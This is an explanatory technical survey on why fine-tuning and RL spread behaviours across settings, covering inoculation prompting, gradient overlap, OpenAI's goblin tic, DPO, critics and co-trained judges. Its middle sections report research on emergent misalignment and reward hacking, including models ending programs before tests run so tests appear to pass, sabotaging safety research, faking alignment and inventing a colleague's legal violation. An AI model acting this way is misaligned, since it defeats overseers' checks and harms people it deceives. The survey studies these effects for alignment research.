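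### When the unwanted trait comes with a wanted one

A method can look successful only because it stops the model from learning much, so Riché and colleagues compared methods on nine tasks in which the data taught a wanted and an unwanted trait together, such as answering in French and giving dangerous advice about extreme sports. On average, inoculation prompting and preventative steering achieved a better trade-off between keeping the wanted trait and suppressing the unwanted one than concept ablation did. Methods that suppressed the unwanted trait more strongly usually kept less of the wanted one, and the differences between the best methods were uncertain.

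Inoculation prompting was among the weakest methods when the model refused to show the trait on request, as with hate speech, or was unable to, as with a cipher it had never learned. Riché and colleagues instead train a small LoRA adapter, a removable set of weights, on the unwanted trait alone. They attach it, frozen, while training the model on the real task, and then discard it. The basic version of this method worked in these cases too. In three tasks where inoculation prompting had left new triggers for the unwanted trait, they found none with it. But it retained less of the wanted trait than inoculation prompting did.

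Filtering has a different problem if most examples contain both traits, because removing every example with the unwanted trait leaves little to learn from. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) studied six such datasets, in which only 5% of the examples showed the wanted trait alone. Training on just those examples taught much less of the wanted trait. Repeating them many times helped, but sometimes badly damaged response quality.

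Ordinary inoculation attaches the request to every example, so no example shows the wanted trait without it. Dymkiewicz and colleagues instead paired the clean examples with varied ordinary prompts, repeated them until they made up 25% of training, and kept the request on the other examples. Compared with ordinary inoculation, this reduced the unwanted trait under unrelated prompts in all six cases and preserved more of the wanted trait on average. Repeating the clean examples without removing the request helped less, so the change of prompts contributed to the gain. The model still showed the unwanted trait when prompted to.

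The method depends on identifying the clean examples correctly. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues put examples with both traits among the clean ones, the unwanted trait became much more common. Leaving clean examples among those with the request did little harm, so a developer should treat an example as clean only when confident that it is.

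## Why does training in one setting change behaviour in others?

Filtering, steering and inoculation prompting are all meant to stop a model from applying what it learned in training to situations where that is unwanted. Training in one setting affects others because a model uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update that changes one answer usually changes others too. A short calculation gives the approximate size of these changes.

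### How an update reaches other prompts

Gradient-based data attribution uses the dot product of two gradients to estimate how a training example affects a behaviour, and the same estimate works for RL. Suppose the model writes response $A$ to prompt $x$ and receives reward $r$. In its simplest form, an RL step with learning rate $\eta$ moves the parameters $\theta$ by $\eta\, r\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(A \mid x)$, so the log-probability of a response $B$ to some other prompt $x'$ changes by

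$$\Delta \log \pi(B \mid x') \;\approx\; \eta\, r\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi(B \mid x') \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi(A \mid x)$$

If the dot product is positive, rewarding $A$ also makes $B$ more likely. If it is negative, $B$ becomes less likely, and if it is zero, $B$'s probability doesn't change. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the corresponding formula for SFT, which Ren and Sutherland derived in 2024.

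A linear model with two weights illustrates this. Its input is a pair of numbers, and it computes a score by multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results. The gradient of the score with respect to the weights is therefore the input itself. A training step on (1, 1) that adds 1 to each weight raises that input's score by 2. It also raises the score of (1, 0) by 1, although the model never trained on that input. The score of (1, −1) doesn't change, because (1, −1) is at right angles to (1, 1), and the score of (1, −2) falls by 1.

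Now suppose the first number is 1 for every prompt, and the second is 1 only when the user has chosen a certain personality for the chatbot. If a developer rewards a habit only under that personality, where the input is (1, 1), the training still has half as much effect without it, where the input is (1, 0). Both numbers are 1 in every training example, so the examples don't determine which weight should change. Weight changes of (1, 1), (2, 0) and (0, 2) fit equally well, and gradient descent produces (1, 1), the shortest of the three. If the developer also trained on prompts without the personality and held their score at zero, only (0, 2) would fit. Restricting a habit to one condition therefore requires training examples from the other conditions too.

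### Why gradients in large models overlap

Training a large model on one topic can change its behaviour on others because it relies on many of the same weights for grammar, tone and format, whatever the topic. If gradients from real text were random, any two would be almost exactly at right angles among billions of parameters, and we might expect training on one topic to have little effect on others.

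*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* measured the overlap, in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, between the first training step on several datasets and the gradient of a preference for harmful answers to unrelated questions. For ordinary chat data, the cosine between the two was 0.023, which is small but about 8,000 times the 0.000003 measured for a random direction.

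Contexts overlap far more in the last layer. There, the model represents each context $x$ as a feature vector $\phi(x)$ and scores each possible next token by the dot product of $\phi(x)$ with that token's vector. Rewarding the word "goblin" in context $x$ moves the vector for "goblin" towards $\phi(x)$, so its score in another context $x'$ rises in proportion to $\phi(x)\cdot\phi(x')$. In *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, Tomihari (2026) found average cosines between feature vectors of 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B. If two feature vectors have equal length and a cosine of 0.6, the score rises 60% as much in the second context as in the first. Tomihari also proves that when no two feature vectors have a negative dot product, the update to the token vectors raises the rewarded token's score more than any other token's in every context. Updates to the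 other layers can strengthen or offset this effect.

Overlap between the gradients of different prompts favours responses that work on all of them. Suppose 100 prompts have gradients of equal length, with a cosine of $c$ between each pair. Training on all of them moves the response to each prompt $1 + 99c$ times as far as training on that prompt alone, which is the same distance for $c = 0$ and about 50 times as far for $c = 0.5$. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) found almost no such overlap among correct answers to different prompts (0.03), but did find it for an exploit that works on every prompt. Every prompt in the batch therefore helps to teach the exploit, while the model has to learn each correct answer largely separately.

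All of this is exact only for very small steps. In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) tested on 14 language tasks whether gradients stay stable enough for this description to hold over a whole fine-tuning run. They often did when a prompt turned the task into filling in a missing word. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that penalizing movement away from the pretrained parameters can keep training within the range where the description holds. In a long RL run the gradients change, so the formula is better for explaining why changes spread than for predicting where the run will end.

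### The goblins in ChatGPT

In November 2025, after OpenAI launched GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly familiar with them. The company looked for verbal tics and included "goblin" and "gremlin" because a safety researcher suggested them. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem alarming at the time.

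GPT-5.4 brought a bigger rise, and this time OpenAI found a pattern. Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt asked for playful language and a sense of the world's strangeness. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of mentions of "goblin". On average, they mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses did.

OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare RL outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with other outputs for the same task. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out because it tended to score the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets. This could explain the goblins under the Nerdy prompt, but goblins also appeared without that prompt, and developers had applied the reward only with it. OpenAI tracked both conditions over training and found that mentions without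 the prompt rose by nearly the same relative proportion as mentions with it.

An equal relative rise is an equal change in log-probability, the quantity in the gradient formula. Training under the Nerdy prompt had therefore raised the word's log-probability about as much without the prompt as with it, so the effect spread more completely than in the linear example. The 78-to-1 ratio doesn't contradict this, because it compares how common the word is in each setting, not how much training increased it there. If goblins were already 78 times as common under the Nerdy prompt and both rates then tripled, the ratio would still be 78.

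This is good evidence of transfer between conditions, but OpenAI describes no control run without the Nerdy reward, so some other reward that applied in both conditions could have contributed.

OpenAI also describes a second route, through data reuse. Developers take rollouts from RL and use them as SFT examples, so a habit that RL has made more common can enter the data for later training. A search of GPT-5.5's SFT data found many examples with goblins and gremlins, along with a surplus of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

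The evidence for this route is weaker. The search found the examples in the data but did not measure how much they changed the model. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4, as we would expect from reuse. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the faulty reward may also have affected it directly. Repeating its SFT without the creature examples would help separate the two routes, but OpenAI reports no such run.

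Reuse matters more than a single round suggests, because it can compound. In a simplified model with invented numbers, a tic appears in a small share $p$ of one generation's answers after SFT, and RL multiplies that share by $k$. A share $s$ of the next generation's SFT examples are rollouts from this one, and the tic has a background rate of $h$ in the rest. The next generation then starts at

$$p_{\text{next}} = s\,k\,p + (1-s)\,h$$

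With $k = 3$ and $s = 0.5$, the tic grows by at least half in every generation. With $s = 0.2$, it settles at twice the background rate. If the developer removes the reward, so that $k = 1$, but still draws half the data from rollouts, the excess over the background rate only halves each generation. To remove the excess sooner, the developer needs to filter the reused data.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered out training data that contained creature words. Such a filter would miss a preference passed on through number sequences. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, and employees who tested that model in Codex immediately noticed its references to goblins. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, that forbids talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures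 unless they are clearly relevant to the request.

### From insecure code to general misconduct

A verbal tic is easy to spot and does little harm, but much more serious behaviour can also spread. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the answers did not disclose. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as recommending violence as a way to make quick money. Its answers were harmful 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance. This emergent misalignment largely disappeared when the training examples presented the same kind of code as material for a security course, so the code alone was not enough to cause it in GPT-4o.

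Replications in 2026 confirmed the effect but found that it varies between models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reproduced it in GPT-4o, then trained 12 open models on both insecure and secure code, with two random seeds each. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which both have more than 200 billion parameters, became significantly more misaligned from the insecure code on both seeds. The misalignment appeared late in training. At the last checkpoint before it appeared, the models had learned 93% of the coding task on average, so the paper recommends stopping training early.

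Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested eight newer or smaller open models on 13 datasets, including bad advice as well as code. They measured eight kinds of misconduct, such as deception and discrimination, on prompts outside the training topic. Their score is the share of the remaining room for misconduct that fine-tuning used up:

$$\Delta_b = \frac{r_b(\text{after}) - r_b(\text{before})}{1 - r_b(\text{before})}$$

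For instance, a rise from 20% to 60% gives 0.5. The average score ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The two newest models scored lowest, and model size made no clear difference. The result on size need not conflict with *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, because the largest model in this comparison has 70 billion parameters and most of the datasets are not code.

Neither extreme is easy to interpret. Ministral also lost 6.7 points of general capability, so some of its wrong answers may reflect damage rather than a change in disposition. Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual architecture, and the LoRA adapters reached the attention layers in only 16 of its 64 blocks, so the training may have had less effect on it. Each result comes from one training run.

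A developer who relies on a short set of questions could also miss the behaviour that changed. Averaged over the eight models, fine-tuning on insecure code produced a misalignment rate of zero on Betley's eight questions, but discrimination rose by 0.18 on the scale above. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one kind of misconduct.

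Superficial features of the data can also distort the results. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on risky financial advice and then on safe advice. About 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment caused by the risky advice, and further training on risky advice then had little effect. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and they could make the model misaligned again.

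### What the model already associates with bad code

The gradient formula allows training on one input to change behaviour on others, but it doesn't explain why training on insecure code should lead to advice about violence. One explanation is that the model learned in pretraining to represent what kind of person is writing. Flawed code with no warning is evidence of a careless or malicious author, so fine-tuning on it strengthens the representation of such an author, which affects answers on every topic. Another explanation is that the directions that help with the narrow task happen to affect unrelated behaviour too.

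*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* supports the idea that a model represents an author. The experiment used a model that had not been fine-tuned and compared its activations on identical text after a system prompt describing either a reckless or a cautious speaker. The differences in four unrelated domains, including code and medicine, shared a few directions. Adding these directions to the same model's activations raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 45.4%, while a random direction of equal size had no effect.

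Other results from the same study complicate this explanation. The first training step on insecure code pushed the model towards harmful answers more strongly than a step on the same code in an educational setting, but the difference was only about 7% of the push the two had in common. A step on ordinary chat pushed at least as hard. After 375 steps, the models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on educational code 4.5% to 8.0%, the reverse of Betley's result. Removing the directions during training, which prevents broad misalignment, also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour. The directions clearly matter, but they may represent something broader than a bad character.

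In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning shifted a model's activations in similar directions on training prompts and unrelated test prompts, as expected from the gradient account. Misalignment usually increased as the training loss fell, and changing the learning-rate schedule did not produce a model that learned the bad financial advice equally well without becoming misaligned. Early stopping may therefore help less with harmful advice than with code. Zhang and colleagues also found that training on the most downvoted human answers to chemistry questions caused misalignment, so hidden traces from an AI teacher can't be the whole cause.

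The question remains open. In October 2026, *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* listed at least nine hypotheses about why training one trait into a model also changes others. Two of them are that models are biased towards simple features and that their traits correlate much as human personality traits do.

### From cheating on tests to framing a colleague

Betley's team supplied the bad examples, but in November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model could acquire similar misconduct from RL in the coding environments Anthropic uses to train its products. They first taught a pretrained model about a few reward hacks, through either synthetic documents or hints in the prompt. One hack ends a program before its tests run, so that the tests appear to pass. RL then rewarded the hacks, and models that learned them also cooperated with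 malicious users, sabotaged safety research and pretended to be aligned, none of which the coding tasks required. Inoculation prompting prevented most of this misconduct.

Outsiders can't rerun that experiment because Anthropic's models and environments are private. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, rebuilt it at the UK AI Security Institute with open models from the Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS families. All four models learned to hack under most settings when the prompt contained hints, even though it also told them not to hack. With synthetic documents alone, only the two Olmo models learned to hack.

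The broader misconduct was much less consistent. Across six tests, the worst model trained on documents alone averaged a misconduct rate of 12.8%, but about five sixths of that came from a single test. In that test, the model works as a trading assistant and can gain influence by inventing a legal violation by a human colleague, which it did 65% of the time. Its rates on the other tests were 5.5% or lower. In two of the four models, the synthetic documents had also raised misalignment before any RL, so RL does not account for all of the misconduct in those models. Anthropic had not seen this effect.

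*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports a clearer result with Llama-3.3-70B, using 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so that an honest solution would fail. Misalignment rose when the model discovered hacking, and runs in which it never did showed no such rise. Because the timing matched across several runs, hacking itself is a more likely cause than RL in general.

They then tried to change what the model associated with reward hacking. Before RL, they trained it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way to find flaws. The model came to describe hacking favourably, even when challenged, but after RL it was more misaligned than without the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across runs compared with 0.25 to 0.36. In a second experiment, documents linked reward hacking to consequentialist ethics, an association the model did not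 already have. After RL taught this model to hack, it gave more consequentialist answers to ethical questions. Neither the documents alone nor RL alone had this effect.

This suggests that what a model learns in one setting carries over to others through associations formed in earlier training, and that adding a new association is easier than removing an old one. It also means that asking a model about its views is a poor way to predict how further training will change it. But Jose and Stastny tested one model and a fairly small amount of text, so a larger or better-designed set of documents might succeed.

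Hacks also spread between tasks and training stages. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that hacks learned on its puzzles carried over to domains outside training, and that hacking present before RL can increase greatly during RL, even in weak models. A developer who trains a new model on rollouts from a run with undetected hacking could start the same process in that model.

### Catastrophic forgetting

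When the dot product in the gradient formula is negative, learning one thing makes another less likely. In the linear example, the step that raised the score of (1, 1) by 2 lowered the score of (1, −2) by 1. Catastrophic forgetting, a long-standing problem in neural networks, is a large loss of this kind, in which training on new data overwrites weights that earlier abilities depend on. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) collects past measurements for language models, which range from a loss of about 2 points on MMLU when DPO follows SFT to a loss of about 10 points after a series of fine-tuning tasks. Some researchers believe that abilities that seem lost often survive in the weights, and that fine-tuning mainly changes which task the model infers from a prompt.

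RL usually causes less forgetting than SFT. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found this in Llama and Qwen models on instruction following, general knowledge and arithmetic, while RL matched or beat SFT on the new task. They traced the advantage to training on the model's own responses, not to the KL penalty. *RL's Razor* (2025) compared dozens of runs and found that the KL divergence between the old and new policies predicted forgetting.

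Training on a model's own text changes the model less than training on other text, partly because the gradients are smaller. When SFT trains on a token to which the model gives probability $p$, the gradient on that token's logit has size $1-p$. A token from the model's own writing might have a probability of 0.9, which gives a gradient of 0.1. A surprising token from someone else's text, with a probability of 0.01, gives a gradient of 0.99, about ten times as large.

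Distance from the old policy is only part of the explanation. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) examined the attention heads of a small Qwen model trained to answer science questions. It found that SFT disrupted more of the heads' earlier functions than RL did, but that the model learned the new task faster with SFT. Part of the difference in forgetting between SFT and RL may come from the settings researchers chose. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) reports that when developers select settings for retaining old abilities as well as for learning the new task, SFT causes far less forgetting than earlier studies found.

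Developers can mix old data into the new training, penalise changes to important weights, adjust gradients that conflict with earlier tasks, or give tasks separate experts. These measures would not necessarily have stopped the goblins, because they protect abilities that the developer knows about and measures, and an unwanted habit can spread without lowering any benchmark score. Both the goblins and the misconduct after reward hacking came from RL, even though it is the method that causes less forgetting.

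### Training depends on spread

If every pair of prompts had gradients at right angles, nothing would be forgotten and no tic would spread, but training would be almost useless. A model taught to refuse one request for help with a poison would not refuse the same request in other words. Developers train on a few million examples at most and expect the trained behaviour to carry over to prompts nobody has written yet. Tomihari cites earlier work in which RL from human feedback improved a model's performance on unfamiliar kinds of prompt but made its answers less varied.

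Developers therefore need some learned behaviours to spread widely and others to stay narrow, but the same update rule applies to both. They can influence how far a behaviour spreads by choosing which examples to train on. In the linear model, a habit stayed confined to one personality once training also included prompts without that personality. For the Nerdy reward, the equivalent would have been to score creature metaphors in ordinary conversations too, which OpenAI had no reason to do before it knew that the reward favoured goblins.

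## What happens when the reward and the model are trained together?

OpenAI could trace the goblins to the Nerdy reward and then remove that reward because it was a signal separate from the model. Some training methods give up that separation. DPO has no reward model, some RL methods put the policy and a second estimator into one network, and others keep changing the judge while the policy learns from it.

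### The reward inside DPO

Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in 2023. They started from the formula for the best policy with a KL penalty, in which the policy's probabilities follow from the reward, and solved it for the reward instead. Taking logarithms gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a language model, because it is a sum over every possible response. But it depends only on the prompt, and the preference loss uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt. The term $\beta\log Z(x)$ appears in both scores and cancels:

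$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

Putting this difference into the Bradley–Terry loss, with the policy in training $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$, gives the DPO loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

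The DPO loss uses only the probabilities that two models give to responses already in the dataset, so the developer needs neither a reward model nor rollouts. This makes DPO simpler than RL, and it takes less compute.

The implied reward is $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Anyone with both checkpoints can calculate it for any response and test it on a reward benchmark, but they can't replace it with a better one without changing the policy, because it is computed from the policy's own probabilities. Lowering the implied reward for flattery, for example, means making the policy less likely to flatter, which requires more training.

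The implied reward also depends on the reference model and $\beta$. Suppose the policy gives a response a probability of 2%, and $\beta = 0.1$. If the reference model gives the response 1%, the implied reward is about +0.07. If the reference model gives it 4%, the same policy implies a reward of about −0.07. Doubling $\beta$ doubles both rewards.

Retraining with a new $\beta$ has a different effect. If people prefer one response to another 73% of the time, a perfect fit requires the preferred response's reward to be one point higher, whatever $\beta$ is. To reach that lead, the policy has to multiply the reference model's odds of the preferred response over the other by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 7 when $\beta = 0.5$ and about 22,000 when $\beta = 0.1$. Two DPO runs with different values of $\beta$ can therefore learn the same preference from the same data and behave very differently.

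An auditor can still test the trained policy's responses. Lamparth and colleagues prove that their test for a reward repair, which compares the responses of policies trained before and after the repair, also works for DPO. Before training, though, an auditor can examine only the preference data.

### What an audit of preference data found

*When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed et al., 2025) examines five open datasets for DPO: TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer and Code-Preference-Pairs. An independent reward model, FsfairX, scored both responses in every pair. In the first four datasets, it agreed with the recorded preference only 70% to 80% of the time. Agreement was higher for Code-Preference-Pairs, perhaps because a syntax error or missing feature is easy to recognise. Many HelpSteer pairs gave DPO little to learn from because their two responses had nearly equal scores.

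The reward model makes mistakes too, so its disagreement with 20% to 30% of the labels does not mean that all of those labels are wrong. If it picks the better response 85% of the time, and its errors are unrelated to those in the labels, then 75% agreement implies that about 14% of the labels are wrong. It may be much less accurate on mathematics. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested how well it judged whether answers to mathematics problems were correct, and measured its accuracy at 49.5%, about what guessing would give. That test used single answers, not pairs, but it makes the disagreements on mathematics hard to interpret. Djuhera and colleagues did, however, get broadly similar results with a second reward model.

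They then built a new dataset, UltraMix, from all five. The first version kept pairs that had a well-written prompt and a recorded preference that agreed with the reward model. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 54.2 over 14 benchmarks after DPO on this version, barely above the 54.0 it reached with TuluDPO, the best of the original datasets. It also did worse at code and at following instructions. The filters had cut the share of information-seeking prompts from 49% to 29%. Adding 20,000 pairs to restore the balance of tasks raised the average to 56.0. The final version also produced the highest average on all seven other models, though it has 30% fewer pairs than TuluDPO.

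For Llama, removing disputed pairs was not enough by itself, and most of the gain came after the team corrected the mix of tasks. The method also brings a reward model, FsfairX, back into the pipeline. FsfairX never scores a rollout, but it determines which preferences the policy learns from, so developers who use UltraMix should audit FsfairX too.

### A policy and a critic in one network

In RL, a method such as PPO also trains a value estimator, or critic, which predicts the final reward from an unfinished response. The policy then learns from the difference between the reward and the prediction, so an answer to an easy question gets little credit for a high score that the critic expected. The critic and the policy both have to process the same text, and developers can save computation by giving them one network with two outputs. Training then minimises a combined loss,

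$$L = L_{\text{policy}} + c\,L_{\text{value}}, \qquad L_{\text{value}} = \mathbb{E}\big[(V(s) - R)^2\big]$$

where $V(s)$ is the prediction from the unfinished response $s$, $R$ is the reward that follows, and $c$ sets the critic's weight.

Suppose the policy loss alone would move two shared weights by (1, 0), and the value loss alone would move them by (−0.5, 1). If the value loss is multiplied by $c = 1$, the weights move by (0.5, 1), only half as far in the direction that helps the policy. With $c = 2$, they don't move in that direction at all, and with $c = 3$, they move against it. A small $c$ reduces this interference but leaves the critic poorly trained. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes both failures. If the value loss dominates, the network's internal features become good for predicting rewards but poor for choosing actions. If the policy loss dominates, the critic becomes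 inaccurate and can destabilise training.

*Phasic Policy Gradient* (2020), which predates most work on RL for language models, offered a compromise for RL agents. It trains a policy network and a critic in two alternating phases. In the policy phase, each network trains on its own objective. In the auxiliary phase, the policy network learns to predict values through an additional output, while a penalty keeps its choice of actions the same. *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that this transfers the critic's knowledge to the policy network's features. *DNA* (2022) separated the training further by adding a third phase for the transfer and giving each phase its own optimiser and settings.

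Another solution is to share the network but block the value loss from changing the shared part. *A New Perspective on Transformers in Online Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (2025) compared the options on control tasks using a transformer, the type of network used in language models. When both losses updated the shared transformer, the gradients grew to extreme values and training collapsed. Blocking the critic's updates to the transformer made the shared version perform about as well as two separate networks. *ADAPT* (2026) uses the same arrangement in a navigation system. The critic can still affect the policy, because its predictions determine how much credit each action gets.

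### Critics in current language-model training

Many language-model developers have avoided the problem by dropping the critic. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), for example, reports using GRPO for its RL stage. GRPO compares each reward with the average reward for responses to the same prompt, instead of with a critic's prediction, so no second objective interferes with the policy. The drawback is that every token in a response gets the same credit, so one mistake at the end of a long proof counts against all the correct steps before it.

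Critics began to return in 2025 and 2026. Wen, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Critic More*, list eight recent methods that train one alongside the policy, mainly as a baseline to subtract from the final reward. A baseline can be wrong without pushing the policy in a wrong direction. If $b$ is the same for every response to a prompt, its average contribution to the update is

$$b\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\nabla\log\pi(y \mid x) = b\,\nabla\sum_y \pi(y \mid x) = 0$$

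because the probabilities always sum to one. A bad baseline makes the updates noisier but doesn't change their average, so a critic used this way is close to being separate in effect, provided it does not share weights with the policy.

Wen and colleagues rely more heavily on the critic. On some problems, their method stops a response after 10,000 tokens and uses the critic's prediction as the reward, so an error in the critic can train the policy incorrectly. The critic and policy also share all their weights, because the critic is the same language model, prompted to rate the unfinished proof from 0 to 1. The two objectives update these weights with separate optimiser states and learning rates.

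The team limited the risk by testing the critic throughout training. The method relies on the critic for a problem only if its error was small the last time that problem came up. A quarter of those problems still get complete responses so that the team can keep measuring the error. In a variant without the check on individual problems, the proof score fell from 13.6% to 13.1% between steps 30 and 40, while a comparable run with the check reached 15.3% at step 40. The full method peaked at 20.6%, compared with 18.5% for GRPO, and passed GRPO's best score with 2.5 times less computing power for generating text. These results show that complete sharing can work, but they don't measure interference, because GRPO has no critic and so also assigns credit differently.

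### A frozen judge against one that keeps learning

A critic predicts rewards but doesn't set them. When the judge that sets the rewards changes during training, the policy's goal changes too. Developers accept this because a policy trained for long enough against a fixed reward model learns to exploit the reward model's errors.

The usual remedy is to collect new preferences on the policy's latest responses and retrain the reward model. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) simulated four rounds of this in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, with a 410-million-parameter policy and a 70-million-parameter reward model. In each round, the previous round's policy wrote responses to 1,000 instructions, and a much larger reward model labelled them in place of human judges. They then trained a new reward model and a new policy. They ran most settings with eight random seeds.

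With only the first reward model, the score from the stand-in fell below zero once the policy had moved far enough from the reference model. After four rounds it stayed positive, though most of the improvement came in the first three rounds and some over-optimisation remained. Training each reward model on the preferences from all rounds worked best. Training on only the latest preferences also helped, even though it used no more data than the first round, so fresh responses are useful in themselves.

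Retraining the reward model did not repair a policy that had already exploited an earlier one. When each round continued from the previous policy, the stand-in's average score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. When each round restarted from the SFT checkpoint, with preferences combined in the same way, the results improved every time. A developer who replaces a faulty reward model may therefore also need to return the policy to an earlier checkpoint.

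Hong and colleagues updated the reward model at every training step. Their reward model compares an answer to a mathematics problem with a reference answer. After each policy update, it trains on a response that a checking program has marked correct, paired with a version that another language model has altered to be wrong. The program is suited to this because 96% of the answers it accepts are correct, although it accepts only 63% of correct answers. The table gives results for Llama-3.2-1B.

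| Source of the reward | Average on five mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (before RL) | 38.5 |
| Checking program alone | 42.2 |
| Frozen reward model | 24.8 |
| Co-trained reward model | 42.7 |

Training against the frozen reward model was far worse than no RL. In a similar run with a Qwen model, the frozen reward model's scores jumped to nearly the maximum while accuracy collapsed. Yet the frozen reward model had an accuracy of 89.4% on a standard test and the co-trained one stayed around 89.7%, so an auditor who relied on this test would have rated them almost equal. But co-training beat the checking program alone by only half a point, so it mainly made a learned reward safe to use on a task where a program already worked well.

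Most tasks that need a learned reward have no such program. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) studies two of these tasks, counselling and creative writing, with a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model. Its method keeps the reward model frozen and adds a changing list of penalties. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 rollouts, looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to score highly, and can add one to the list. Another model then checks each rollout against the list, and the rollout loses half a point for each match.

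| Task | Reward | Best checkpoint | Average late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling (MindEval) | Frozen reward model | 3.69 | 3.39 |
| Counselling (MindEval) | With penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 |
| Creative writing (EQ-Bench) | Frozen reward model | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| Creative writing (EQ-Bench) | With penalties | 62.1 | 60.8 |

Without penalties, about 60% of counselling replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". The same language model, GLM 5.2, wrote the penalties and graded MindEval, which could have favoured the method. However, the method's advantage late in training was about as large when a different model did the grading. Stopping the frozen run at its best checkpoint would have avoided much of the damage, but the developer would have needed a trustworthy benchmark to know when to stop.

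The team also tried to correct the reward model. They added about 15,000 pairs that contrasted good counselling replies with ones showing the listed habits, retrained the reward model, and froze it again. Its test accuracy hardly changed, going from 78.5% to 78.6%. The new policy's MindEval score again rose and then fell, and most of the habits it exploited were new. Retraining once had shifted the weakness to other habits, much as a length penalty can shift a bias to another feature.

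### When the model grades itself

*DeepSeek-V4* describes using the policy as its own judge on tasks that a program can't check. The policy grades responses against written criteria, and its grading is also trained with RL. DeepSeek's reasons are that the judge can use all of the model's reasoning ability and needs few human annotations. The company calls the resulting scores highly robust but reports no comparison with a frozen judge.

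The judge and the policy can make the same mistakes. If the model has learned a false claim, it may both write the claim and mark it as correct, and RL will then reinforce it. When the two roles share weights, an update that makes a style more likely in answers may also raise the grade the model gives to that style. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that a judge and a policy that adapt to each other without outside information can settle on shared shortcuts. It cites URPO, a method that uses one model in both roles. In URPO, the model's own rewards were often not enough to produce a reliable judge, and human preference data remained necessary.

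### Auditing a judge that changes

A developer can audit a frozen judge once, but the audit becomes less relevant as the policy starts to write new kinds of responses. A judge that keeps learning can adapt to them, but each update produces an untested judge. The penalty list is easier to audit than most judges that change during training, because a person can read each new entry in plain language. To audit a co-trained or self-grading model, the developer has to save checkpoints and compare them.

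One useful comparison is to have an old and a new judge each score both old and new responses. In an invented example, the average score in the training log rises from 6.0 to 8.0.

| | Old responses | New responses |
|---|---|---|
| Old judge | 6.0 | 6.5 |
| New judge | 7.4 | 8.0 |

The new judge scores the old responses 1.4 points higher than the old judge did, so most of the rise comes from more lenient grading. Higher scores alone may do no harm, since GRPO subtracts the average score for each prompt, which would cancel the same bonus given to every response. The developer should therefore also check whether the two judges rank responses to the same prompt differently. Where they do, either judge could be wrong, and people or a reliable program must determine which ranking is right.

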